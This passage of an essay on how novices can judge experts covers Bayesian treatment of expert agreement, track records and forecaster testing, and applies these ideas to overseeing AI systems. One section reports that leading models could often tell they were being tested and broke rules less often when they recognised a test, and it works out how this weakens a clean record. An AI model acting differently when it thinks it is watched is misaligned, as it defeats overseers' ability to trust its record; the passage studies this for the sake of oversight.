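Motives are no easier to compare. Sceptics of climate science may take money from oil companies, but many climate scientists depend on grants for their salaries, and all scientists care about prestige. The usual answer is that anyone who disproved the accepted view would become famous. Levy replies that disproving it would take years of work by many laboratories, which would be hard to pay for if the field really did suppress dissent. He doesn't believe that it does, but he argues that a novice who seriously wondered would have no good way to find out.

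Levy compares such a novice to an epistemic trespasser, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's term for an expert who judges questions in another field. If trained experts are unreliable outside their own subjects, novices can hardly do better. According to Levy, people actually use the criteria to extend the trust they already have to new people and claims.

Two people can reason correctly from the same credential and reach opposite conclusions if they hold different beliefs about the institution that awarded it. Suppose both give a climate scientist a 50% chance of being reliable, then learn that a national academy has elected her. One believes the academy is four times as likely to elect a reliable scientist as an unreliable one, and should raise the estimate to 80%. The other believes that a clique controls the academy and that it is twice as likely to elect an unreliable scientist as a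 reliable one, and should lower the estimate to 33%.

No amount of me­thodical care with the credential will bring those two together.

However, Levy's examples are all disputes that have lasted. As he explains, where a criterion works, people use it and the dispute ends. The remaining failures are therefore weak evidence of how often the criteria succeed. A patient who avoids an impostor by checking a licence has used a criterion successfully, but philosophy papers don't cover such cases. Levy accepts that the criteria filter out some bad advice and that reminders to use them can help.

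Checks also differ in how much expertise they require. A novice needs very little to see that a witness is working for one of the parties, but a great deal to compare the pressures on everyone in two research communities. The kind of field also matters. In *A Paradigm for Your Thoughts*, Trubody imagines a non-expert applying Goldman's criteria to economists who disagreed in about 2005 over whether a global recession was likely, and finds the criteria inadequate in a field where several schools of thought compete.

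Levy has since denied that he is a radical sceptic. In *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026), a reply to three critics, he says that novices can gain knowledge from experts and be rationally justified in holding it. He denies only that the criteria provide the grounds for this knowledge, because they can extend a novice's trust but cannot replace it. Even to use the figures on cancer drugs, a novice has to trust the researchers who counted the studies.

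So the criteria are still useful despite the objection, but within limits. They can help someone whose existing trust is mostly sound, and they can expose careless frauds to almost anyone. They cannot correct the judgment of someone who trusts the wrong institutions, unless that person also finds something to check without relying on either side, such as an exoteric premise or a prediction whose outcome is now known. Levy would rather change the information novices see, by giving reliable news sources a wider reach and having widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. That could help many people at once, although somebody would still have to decide which sources were reliable.

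### Is interactional expertise what novices lack?

Levy says that applying the criteria takes deep knowledge of a science and its structure, which he thinks only experts have. But much of what he lists, such as whom specialists defer to and which lines of research they have abandoned, is domain-specific discrimination, which Collins acquired without doing any physics. Someone like Collins could also count as an expert in the "weak" sense that Goldman's paper allows, in which a person knows the evidence in a field and what its prominent researchers think of it, without necessarily being right about the questions they are trying to answer.

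An interactional expert could therefore apply several of the criteria better than a novice. In judging between Allen and Burke, the journalist who really had learned to talk with surgeons might know whether surgeons take exercise scans seriously, and so whether Burke's silence meant anything. The journalist might also know that surgeons laugh about a particular prize. Reporting what surgeons think is not trespassing in Levy's sense, because it relies on their testimony, but deciding for oneself that they are all wrong would be.

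But interactional expertise also requires trust, because it is only as reliable as the specialists who passed it on. Fluency in the specialists' language may not settle an honest disagreement among them, as Collins found when he and Barish argued about noise. This expertise is most useful when the specialists know something that has not reached the public, but a novice who doubts the specialists themselves will get the least from it.

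A novice who has no time to learn a field could ask an interactional expert instead. Goldman ends his paper by asking which intermediaries might make trust in experts less blind, and a journalist with interactional expertise is an obvious candidate. Judging the journalist would still be upward judgement, but an ordinary reader can check more of a journalist's claims than a surgeon's.

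## When agreement among experts counts as evidence

A patient who cannot choose between Allen and Burke might ask more surgeons. If eight out of ten prefer to repair the valve, Goldman thinks that whether this is a good reason to side with Allen depends on how the eight came to agree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Similarly, a rumour is no more credible on the fourth telling if the listener knows that none of the four people checked it.

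### What a second opinion adds

Goldman makes the point precise with Bayes' rule, which tells people how far to change a belief when they get new evidence. Let H be the claim that the experts are discussing, X(H) the fact that expert X believes it, and Y(H) the fact that a second expert, Y, believes it too. P(A | B) means the probability of A if B is true. The strength of X's opinion as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which compares how likely X is to believe H if H is true with how likely X is to believe it if H is false:

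P(X(H) | H) ÷ P(X(H) | not-H).

The novice multiplies their earlier odds on H by this ratio. Suppose they start with even odds, and X would believe H with probability 0.8 if H were true and 0.2 if H were false. The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so the odds become 4 to 1 and the novice should be 80% confident in H.

If Y agrees, the novice needs the ratio for both opinions together, P(X(H) & Y(H) | H) ÷ P(X(H) & Y(H) | not-H). By the rules of probability, this equals

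[P(X(H) | H) ÷ P(X(H) | not-H)] × [P(Y(H) | X(H) & H) ÷ P(Y(H) | X(H) & not-H)].

The left-hand factor is the ratio for X alone, so Y's agreement adds evidence only if the right-hand factor is greater than 1. This means that, given that X believes H, Y must be more likely to believe H if it is true than if it is false.

Goldman calls Y a non-discriminating reflector of X if Y is equally likely to agree with X whether X is right or wrong. A blind follower always agrees, so both probabilities are 1. But Y's agreement is just as worthless as evidence if Y agrees only 70% of the time, as long as that rate is the same in both cases.

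| Second expert | Chance that Y agrees with X if H is true | Chance that Y agrees with X if H is false | Combined ratio | Novice's confidence in H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4 | 0.80 |
| Non-discriminating reflector | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Partly independent | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.86 |
| Fully independent, as good as X | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 | 0.94 |

A follower who copies all of an expert's beliefs is right exactly as often as the expert, but the follower's agreement adds no evidence. Frequent agreement between two experts does not show that they depend on each other, since good experts will often agree because both are usually right.

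### When the majority is wrong

When experts disagree, a novice has to consider how reliable and independent each side is. Suppose that ten experts accept H, but nine of them echo the tenth, and that two others reject H after working independently. If the tenth expert and the two dissenters are each right 80% of the time, the ten together multiply the odds of H by 4, and each dissenter divides them by 4. A novice who starts with even odds should end up only 20% confident in H, despite the ten-to-two majority. Goldman's own example is creationism. He would not expect a novice who knew how creationists and evolutionary scientists form their beliefs to side with the creationists, even if there were more of them.

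Majorities can mislead even when the experts are independent and equally competent. Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, points out that a well-known argument for majorities assumes that an expert's "yes" is as trustworthy as their "no". Suppose a radiologist reports a hairline fracture in 40% of the patients who have one and in only 1% of those who don't. A "yes" multiplies the odds of a fracture by 40, while a "no" multiplies them by about 0.6. If the odds start out even, and one radiologist sees a fracture but two equally good colleagues, working independently, do not, the odds become about 15 to 1 in favour of a fracture.

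### Pollock's default

Novices seldom know these probabilities, so it would help if they could presume that experts are independent until they learn otherwise. The philosopher John Pollock suggested something like this to Goldman. On Pollock's view, people may assume that a factor makes no difference to a probability unless they have evidence that it does. A novice who knows of no connection between X and Y could then count their opinions separately.

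Goldman answers that novices usually do know something relevant. Two experts in the same field have very often learned from the same person or group, even if neither has influenced the other, and a novice can know this without knowing who taught them. This seems a good reason not to presume full independence. But Goldman allows that scientists' readiness to criticise one another may justify presuming partial independence, which is all his condition requires. That might be enough when nearly all the experts agree. He thinks such cases are rare, and when the experts are more evenly divided, the novice needs to know more about the people on each side.

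### Coady's weather forecaster

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that judging by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea but rejects what he calls Goldman's non-independence principle. According to this principle, if a novice knows that two people's opinions are completely non-independent, the second opinion should not change the novice's belief at all.

In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt describe Coady's example of a weather forecaster whose followers accept the forecasts without question. The followers may be good at judging meteorologists even if they are poor meteorologists themselves. If they follow the forecaster because they know his or her record, their agreement gives a novice more reason to believe the forecast.

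Suppose a novice thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin toss. If the novice initially thinks frost is as likely as not, a forecast of frost should make them 70% confident of it. A neighbour who knows nothing about weather has an 80% chance of adopting the forecaster's opinion if the forecaster is good and a 20% chance if not, and otherwise has no opinion. If the neighbour also expects frost, the novice's confidence should rise to 82%. But no number of such neighbours could raise it above 90%, because their agreement is only evidence that the forecaster is good, and even a good forecaster is wrong 10% of the time.

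Coady is right that people who only copy can add evidence, but the example still satisfies Goldman's inequality. Given what the novice knows, the neighbour has a 59% chance of sharing the forecast if it is correct and a 30% chance if it is mistaken, because a correct forecast is more likely to have come from a good forecaster. If Goldman made a mistake, it was to treat everyone who copies as a non-discriminating reflector.

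Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, asks instead whether the novice could have predicted the agreement. If the novice already knew that the neighbour had looked into the forecaster's record and approved of it, the novice would expect the neighbour to agree about frost, so the agreement would add no evidence. The neighbour's approval of the record is the evidence, and it would count just as much if the neighbour had never heard the forecast.

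### Finding out how experts came to agree

A novice can learn something about this without following the experts' reasoning. Goldman describes two ways Y's agreement can count as evidence. Y may have reached H without relying on X, as when two laboratories run separate experiments. Or Y may have started from X's reasons, thought of objections that X had missed, and found answers to them. Even an imperfect check adds some evidence. If Y starts from X's answer, never rejects a correct one and catches half of the mistakes, Y's agreement doubles the odds that X is right. In the earlier example, that would raise the novice's confidence from 80% to 89%.

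The patient can ask whether the second surgeon read the first one's letter before forming an opinion, and whether both relied on the same scan. Better still, the patient can wait to mention the first opinion until after hearing the second. Someone following a scientific dispute can check whether the people on one side used different data, whether they trained together, and whether any of them has ever publicly disagreed with the group's leader. But a novice may think two methods are different when specialists know that both depend on the same doubtful assumption. An interactional expert is more likely to know about that shared assumption.

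Experts can share mistakes without any contact with each other. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. Even if they all discovered the method separately, they will be wrong about the same chickens, so their unanimous verdict deserves only 90% confidence. A single person who disagreed, using an equally reliable method based on head movements, would cancel out their verdict. The philosopher Jack Wright similarly distinguishes experts who decide for themselves from those who have different perspectives, and argues that deciding for oneself is not the same as being probabilistically independent.

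### Asking several AI systems

Copies of one AI model are much like Barnett's chicken-sexers. An overseer who asks a model the same question five times may find that one answer was a random slip, but a consistent mistake will appear in all five answers. Models from different companies may also share mistakes, since they may have learned from much of the same text by similar methods.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes, and two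 closely related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap probably comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest.

Other researchers have estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If k models have an average correlation r between their errors, the usual formula is

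k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent models would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Using only the best model from each family did not help. Some of these errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but Kohli got a similar figure, 2.0 votes, on a test with less disputable answers.

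Newer models are more accurate, but their errors may be even more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

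These figures give a rough idea of what a second model's agreement is worth in Goldman's terms. Suppose two models are each right 92% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. The second model will agree with the first about 96% of the time when the first is right and about 60% of the time when it is wrong. Its agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by about 1.6, while an independent model's agreement would multiply them by 11.5. An overseer who started with even odds should be about 95% confident when the two models agree, but would be over 99% confident after wrongly assuming that their errors were independent.

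A panel can be more accurate than another even if its members are less independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small models that anyone can download. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges, and raised the accuracy of its majority from 90% to 91.5%. Yet a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%, with an effective size of only 1.4.

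A majority vote can also miss a correct answer that some of the voters gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a novice would not have known which one to believe. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

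The pattern also appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites earlier research that typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The people and the models answered different questions, so the comparison is approximate.

Disagreement between models can be a useful warning. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right 91% of the time when the models were unanimous and 63% when they were not. An overseer might also learn more from a second model by giving it different data, or by asking for its answer before showing it the first model's reasoning. Researchers would have to measure whether this made the models' errors more independent, which they can do only on questions with known answers. For a plan that nobody can check, the overseer would have to assume that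 models that make different mistakes on those questions will also make different mistakes about the plan.

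## Track records and tests that a novice can score

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence novices have for choosing between experts. He uses the example of an astronomer who predicts an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people can check the astronomer's calculations, but anybody there on that day will be able to see whether the eclipse happens.

Novices can score some of an expert's past answers because a statement they can't check now may become checkable later. Goldman makes this point in reply to the objection that scoring is circular, since novices have no opinions of their own and so can't tell which answers were right. He argues that whether a statement is esoteric (beyond a person's ability to check) or exoteric (open to checking) depends on who is considering it and when. In 2000, the date of a future eclipse was esoteric for ordinary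 people, but it will be exoteric for people outside that day. If someone's statements of this kind repeatedly turn out to be true, novices can infer that the person has a way of knowing that novices lack, even if they never learn what it is.

Novices can judge repairs in much the same way. A driver who doesn't know why a car won't start can see that it starts after the mechanic has worked on it. Patients can judge doctors this way too, which is the test that Socrates left out. But many patients get better without treatment, so they need to see that treated people recover faster than untreated ones.

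Once novices have verified a few experts, those experts can help them find others. A surgeon with a visibly good record has probably passed on some of that ability to trainees, and can say which colleagues are competent. Credentials and professional agreement then become more useful, because they rest partly on results that outsiders have seen.

### What a good record requires

To score an expert's track record, the novice has to be able to see the outcomes. Goldman admits that this is often impossible in practice. A juror, for example, cannot leave the court to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

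The novice also needs enough cases to rule out luck. Goldman thinks luck is unlikely to explain a correct answer when a question has a huge number of possible answers, as when a doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines. Luck is a much more likely explanation when the answer is yes or no. If 1,000 people toss coins to predict whether a share price will rise each day, about one of them will be right ten days in a row, and a novice may hear only about that one.

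Small differences in ability take a long time to show up. Suppose that in the long run 95% of Allen's heart operations succeed and 90% of Burke's do. If a patient compares each surgeon's last 20 operations, there is a 17% chance that Burke's record will look better and a 21% chance that the two records will be the same.

Finally, the new question has to resemble the old ones. Pauling's successes in chemistry were poor evidence that he was right about vitamin C and cancer. The questions the two experts faced also have to be about equally hard. If other doctors send Burke the most difficult cases, Burke may be the better surgeon and still have the worse record. In *Track Records*, Huang makes a similar point about top scientists who take on only extremely difficult problems.

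### Early luck

Huang mainly argues that track records can mislead even when they are complete, correct and public. In Huang's computer model, simulated scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and gives a probability that the next toss will land heads. A scientist who puts the chance of heads at 30% scores 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if the coin lands heads and 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if it lands tails. A scientist's track record is the average of these scores.

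Some of the scientists process evidence more accurately than others. Each one combines the evidence from their own tosses with the opinions of the colleagues who have the best records. Huang ran this model 600 times for 100 rounds and compared it with a version in which the scientists ranked one another but formed their opinions alone. The scientists who consulted the best performers ended up less accurate on average. Being consulted most was also a much less reliable sign of accuracy.

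Huang attributes this to the early rounds, when some scientists have good records only because they were lucky. Others adopt their opinions, and soon everyone believes nearly the same thing. The records then improve too slowly to separate the good scientists from the rest. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who always says 70% will outscore someone who always says 72% by an average of only 0.0004 per toss. It would take about 8,000 tosses to distinguish that gap clearly from chance.

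It helped a great deal when the scientists waited until the 51st round before consulting anyone. The best records at first belonged to accurate scientists about as reliably as in the version without consultation, and everyone's accuracy improved. Making half of the scientists choose at random whom to consult helped less. Huang notes that a 2022 model by Bruner and Holman gave more optimistic results, partly because its simulated scientists learned only slowly whom to consult.

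The model doesn't include novices, and which scientist a novice believes matters less once all the scientists agree. But the model gives novices a reason to ask when an expert became famous. Once colleagues start copying an expert, the expert's record from then on is hard to compare with theirs, and an expert who became famous after two or three early successes may have been lucky.

### Cognitive islands

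Some fields never produce a result that a novice can judge. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field obvious if an average adult can tell whether its experts succeed, and subtle if only experts can. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because anyone can see whether planes stay in the air. Planes rarely crash, which gives outsiders a reason to trust the whole profession, including the licences that engineers award one another.

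Outsiders can also check some subtle fields indirectly. Hardly anyone can judge a claim in particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on the field, and anyone can see that their reactors work. Nguyen's other examples of subtle fields include abstract painting and number theory, though software that checks proofs now provides a partial test for number theory.

A cognitive island is a subtle field with no such connection to an obvious one. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples. Someone with poor moral judgement will not recognise good moral advice, and no other field seems to depend on moral experts in a way that would expose the bad ones. Other fields come close to being islands for a time. Nguyen cites the philosopher Elijah Millgram's suggestion that the mortgage crash happened partly because outsiders found high finance so hard to check.

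Nguyen argues that people with fairly good judgement can learn from one another on a cognitive island, although some philosophers have concluded that expert advice is useless there, since anyone able to recognise a good adviser would not need one. But he also argues that experts cannot help someone whose judgement is bad, because that person will tend to choose advisers with similar faults, whose advice makes the faults worse. He calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

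Interactional expertise offers little protection here, since it is only as reliable as the specialists it comes from.

### How an ignorant forecaster can pass a test

Even in a field with daily results, a novice has to score them sensibly, which is harder when experts give probabilities. A forecaster who says there is a 60% chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Economists have studied the problem by imagining a forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day and a tester who does not know what determines the weather. A test is a rule for deciding which combinations of forecasts and weather should lead the tester to reject the forecaster.

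The tester wants a test that honest experts pass and ignorant forecasters fail. A forecaster who announces the true probabilities should have only a small chance, ε, of being rejected, whatever process produces the weather.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple example of a test that is easy to beat. The tester compares the average forecast with the proportion of wet days, and after a certain number of days rejects any forecaster for whom the two differ by too much. An ignorant forecaster can give a 50% chance of rain on the first day, then say 100% after each wet day and 0% after each dry one. The sum of the forecasts never differs from the number of wet days by more than half a day, so the forecaster passes. This is true even if wet and dry days alternate, in which case every forecast after the first is completely wrong.

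A stricter test looks separately at each forecast, and checks, for example, that it rained on about 40% of the days when the forecaster said 40%. Forecasters who pass are said to be calibrated. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that an ignorant forecaster can pass this test too, by choosing some forecasts at random. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result to any test that does not reject the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni later stated it for tests that can run indefinitely, under these conditions:

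- The test passes a truthful forecaster with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever process produces the weather.
- Any rejection depends only on the weather and the forecasts so far. The tester does not use what the forecaster would have said if the weather had been different, or predictions about days still to come.
- The forecaster knows the test. If the tester picks a test at random, the forecaster knows the probability of each one.
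- The forecaster can randomise.

Under these conditions, for any δ greater than 0 and no greater than 1 − ε, some random way of choosing forecasts will pass the test with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every possible sequence of weather. If a truthful forecaster passes 95% of the time, an ignorant one can therefore pass with a probability as close to 95% as they like, however much data the tester collects.

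The proof treats the test as a game against an imaginary opponent called Nature. Nature chooses the weather, and the forecaster wins if the test never rejects the forecasts. Suppose that the forecaster knew the probabilities with which Nature would choose each sequence of weather. The forecaster could simply announce those probabilities. They would be the truth, so the forecaster would win with probability at least 1 − ε. This means that the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy Nature could use:

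for every strategy of Nature, some forecasts pass with probability ≥ 1 − ε.

A minimax theorem then allows the order to be reversed. In games that meet its conditions, a player who can do well by replying to the opponent's strategy can do almost equally well by choosing a random strategy first:

some random choice of forecasts passes with probability ≥ 1 − ε − δ, for every strategy of Nature.

The forecaster needs to know the test to find this strategy, but needs no knowledge of the weather. Games with infinitely many strategies do not always meet the theorem's conditions, so Olszewski and Sandroni limit each day's forecast to a finite list of probabilities. They also assume that the test's result does not depend on the future. The proof shows only that a winning strategy exists, and calculating it might be very hard.

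None of this helps an ignorant person predict eclipses. A novice could choose to believe only forecasters who correctly name the day, but that test breaks the first condition because it also rejects honest experts when the outcome is a matter of chance. This doesn't matter for eclipses, which experts can predict, but the test would be a bad way to judge doctors who correctly say that an operation has a 70% chance of success.

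Testers can also get around the theorem by asking the forecaster at the start for a complete theory, meaning the predictions they would make after every possible sequence of weather. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test of this kind that an ignorant forecaster cannot reliably pass. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, showed that a tester who starts with some beliefs about the process can usually tell informed from uninformed experts, but will reject some informed ones.

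*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) may offer the most practical test for a novice. The test requires an expert to name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An uninformed expert cannot manipulate it, but it works only if the expert's theory is of a kind that people can learn from data.

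### Two forecasters are easier to test than one

A novice choosing between two experts does not have to decide whether either of them knows the truth, only which of them has done better. One way is to multiply together the probabilities that each forecaster gave to what actually happened. The result is the forecaster's likelihood. In this invented example, Reed studies the weather and Shaw knows nothing about it and always says 50%:

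| Day | Weather | Reed's chance of rain | Shaw's chance of rain | Probability Reed gave to the actual weather | Probability Shaw gave to the actual weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wet | 80% | 50% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Dry | 30% | 50% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Wet | 90% | 50% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Wet | 20% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Dry | 10% | 50% | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Reed's likelihood is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.091, and Shaw's is 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031. Reed's is about 2.9 times Shaw's, despite a bad forecast on day 4. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) turns the likelihoods into a score by dividing one expert's likelihood by the sum of both, which gives Reed 0.091 ÷ (0.091 + 0.031), or about 0.74. After four runs like this one, Reed's likelihood would be about 71 times Shaw's, and Reed's score would be about 0.99.

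Shaw cannot easily cheat this test. Suppose that Reed's forecasts are the true probabilities, and that today's is 80%. If Shaw says 50%, Shaw's likelihood relative to Reed's changes by a factor of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 if it rains and 0.5 ÷ 0.2 if it doesn't. The average, weighted by the true probabilities, is

0.8 × (0.5 ÷ 0.8) + 0.2 × (0.5 ÷ 0.2) = 1.

The average can never be more than 1, whatever Shaw forecasts, so Shaw has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever getting ahead of Reed by a factor of 20. In *Comparative testing of experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove that such a test can identify the informed expert to any desired degree of precision within a fixed time. Kavaler and Smorodinsky explain that the exception is an uninformed expert whose forecasts are close to the informed one's, in which case a novice loses little by following either.

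*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) extends the calibration test to compare experts. The test groups together all the days on which, for example, one forecaster gave a 40% chance of rain and the other gave 30%. The proportion of those days that were wet cannot match both forecasts, so at least one forecaster must fail if there are enough such days. A truthful forecaster is certain to pass in the long run. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside a truthful one is certain to fail, except on a set of true processes that is small in the topological sense in which fractions are a small part of the number line.

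These guarantees hold only if one of the forecasters is informed. If neither is, comparing their likelihoods will still produce a winner. Kavaler and Smorodinsky imagine a 50% chance of rain every day, with one forecaster who always says 60% and another who always says 10%. After five wet days and five dry ones, the first forecaster's likelihood would be 135 times the second's, which shows only that the second was much worse.

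Feinberg and Stewart's method has some power even then. In a stricter version of their test, two ignorant forecasters can both pass only on a small set of weather sequences, although a truthful forecaster may sometimes fail. The two must choose their random forecasts separately, because if they coordinate, they can act as one forecaster and both pass. So a comparison, like a count of experts who agree, is worth more when the experts are independent.

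### When nobody sees what the other choice would have done

Two weather forecasters are easy to compare because both can be checked against the same weather. But a patient who has a heart valve repaired never finds out how a replacement would have turned out. Medical researchers deal with this by giving different treatments to large groups of similar patients, but governments and companies often cannot try both options.

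*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) models this problem as a government that makes decisions and an opposition that recommends alternatives. One of them has better information, and the public sees only the results of the government's decisions. If both simply choose what they think is best, the public cannot tell from those results whether following the opposition would have been better.

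Babichenko then supposes that each side cares only about winning the public's test, and considers tests that score each decision and average the scores. Some test of this kind can identify the better-informed side if both sides commit themselves at the same time, but no such test works in general if one side can respond to the other's choice, as oppositions usually do.

When there are two options, even a test that reliably identifies the better-informed side may lead to worse decisions, because it gives the government a reason to choose the option that scores well even if the other would work better. Babichenko proves that the public may then get no more than half the benefit of the best decisions, which it could have had by choosing at random. This is an extreme case, since real governments care about more than one test. But it gives a patient or a committee a good reason to ask rival experts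 for their recommendations separately, before either has heard the other's.

### Track records and AI plans

Suppose an AI system proposes to clean up a polluted aquifer by releasing an engineered microbe. Some of its claims will soon become exoteric. The overseer can find out within weeks whether the microbe breaks down the pollutant in a tank at the predicted rate, and within months whether it does so in a sealed sample of the local soil. But the claim that the microbe will do no harm over the next 50 years will remain esoteric until it is too late to act on the result.

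Before anyone starts work, the overseer can ask for numerical predictions of the early results, with dates. A rival system can predict the same results without seeing the first system's answers. Once the results are in, the overseer can compare how probable each system had said they were, without understanding any microbiology. The most useful predictions are the ones where the systems disagree, since identical forecasts leave the ratio of those probabilities unchanged. If the two systems share most of their errors, they may disagree about very little, and both could be wrong about the microbe.

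Good early predictions make it more likely that the system understands how the microbe behaves in a tank, but the microbe's behaviour in an aquifer also depends on other things. Errors can also accumulate over a long plan. If a system gets 99% of steps right, and its errors are independent and can't be corrected, it would complete a 100-step plan without a mistake only 37% of the time.

Rare disasters are hard to rule out with a track record. If a system fails disastrously on one task in 100, there is about a 5% chance that it will complete 300 tasks without a disaster. So 300 successes are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1 in 100. But if a failure would be irreversible, the overseer may want to know that the chance is below 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 successes on comparable tasks. A plan that nobody has tried may have no comparable tasks. Dividing the plan into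 reversible stages would help more than a longer record on short tasks, because each stage gives the overseer new evidence and a chance to stop.

A track record is also weaker evidence if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside researchers found that leading models could often tell that they were being tested, and that some broke rules less often when they recognised a test. Suppose an untrustworthy system would break the rules in 10% of tasks. It would have only a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 tests without breaking them, so a clean record would multiply the odds that a system is trustworthy by 194. But if the untrustworthy system recognises 95% of the tests and behaves well in those, it has a 78% chance of a clean record, and the same record would multiply the odds by only 1.3.

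A system's ability to recognise tests affects its record of good conduct more than its record of correct predictions. It can behave well because it has recognised a test, but that does not help it predict how fast a new microbe will break down a pollutant. A run of precise and correct predictions is therefore good evidence of ability, provided the answers were not in its training data. It is much weaker evidence of how the system will use that ability when it is no longer being tested. Overseers can learn more about that by checking samples of the system's ordinary work, though such work seldom includes a chance to do something irreversible.

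## What a little training does to a person's judgement

Hardwig advised patients not to diagnose themselves after reading a little about their problem. An overseer who takes a short course in microbiology before judging the plan for the aquifer might run the same risk. The course could improve the overseer's judgement or only increase their confidence in it.

Overconfidence can do harm even if everything taught in the course is true. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time but believes they are right 73% of the time, and knows their adviser is right 70% of the time. They will go with their own opinion whenever they and the adviser disagree, so they will be right 60% of the time. A complete novice who always deferred to the adviser would be right 70% of the time.

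### The beginner's bubble

The figure of 73% comes from research in which participants learned to diagnose imaginary "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. *Overconfidence among beginners*, by the psychologists Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning (2018), reports six studies of how confidence develops as people learn. In four of them, participants learned to make judgements from several imperfect clues, such as the zombies' symptoms. The symptoms were helpful but never conclusive, so nobody had good reason to feel certain.

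Duke reports in *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse* that participants were right 55% of the time at the start and thought they were right 50% of the time. After a few more correct diagnoses, they were still right less than 60% of the time but put their accuracy at 73%. Sanchez and Dunning call this overconfidence a "beginner's bubble". VICE reports that there were 40 participants, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

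They traced the bubble to theories people formed after only a few cases. Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022), in *Do Your Own Research*, compare this to judging whether a coin is fair. If one coin lands heads five times out of five and another three times out of five, most people feel ready to judge the first coin but not the second. Yet five flips of a fair coin will all match about one time in 16. A beginner whose first few diagnoses happen to be right can be misled just as easily. In the zombie experiments, later cases exposed faults in the participants' theories, and their confidence levelled off for a while as their accuracy slowly improved.

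In the other two studies, Sanchez and Dunning found a similar pattern in how people rate their own financial literacy. The ratings rose steeply among young adults, levelled off at older ages, then rose again late in life, while actual knowledge increased slowly and steadily with age. Differences between generations could explain some of this.

### Courses that make invented terms sound familiar

A proper course does not necessarily prevent the problem. Atir and Dunning (2025), in *Learning More Than You Can Know*, asked students whether they were familiar with finance terms the researchers had made up. Students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed to know more of these terms than students from a comparison class. They were also more confident that they could answer questions about the terms, even with a reward at stake.

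The same thing happened with a class on psychology and law. In a talk published as *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), Dunning says that 83% of the class claimed some knowledge of legal concepts that did not exist. Two years later, the students still claimed to know more than they did.

Students who choose a finance class may differ from those who don't, so Atir and Dunning also ran two experiments that randomly assigned people to an introduction to GPS or to another topic. Those who learned about GPS claimed to know more invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real material the training had not covered, even after the researchers allowed for their test scores. Atir and Dunning think the training made people feel more expert and gave them a rough picture of the subject that almost any plausible phrase would fit. Someone who has just learned that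 a receiver compares signals from several satellites can guess a sensible meaning for "signal offset mapping", and may mistake the guess for a memory.

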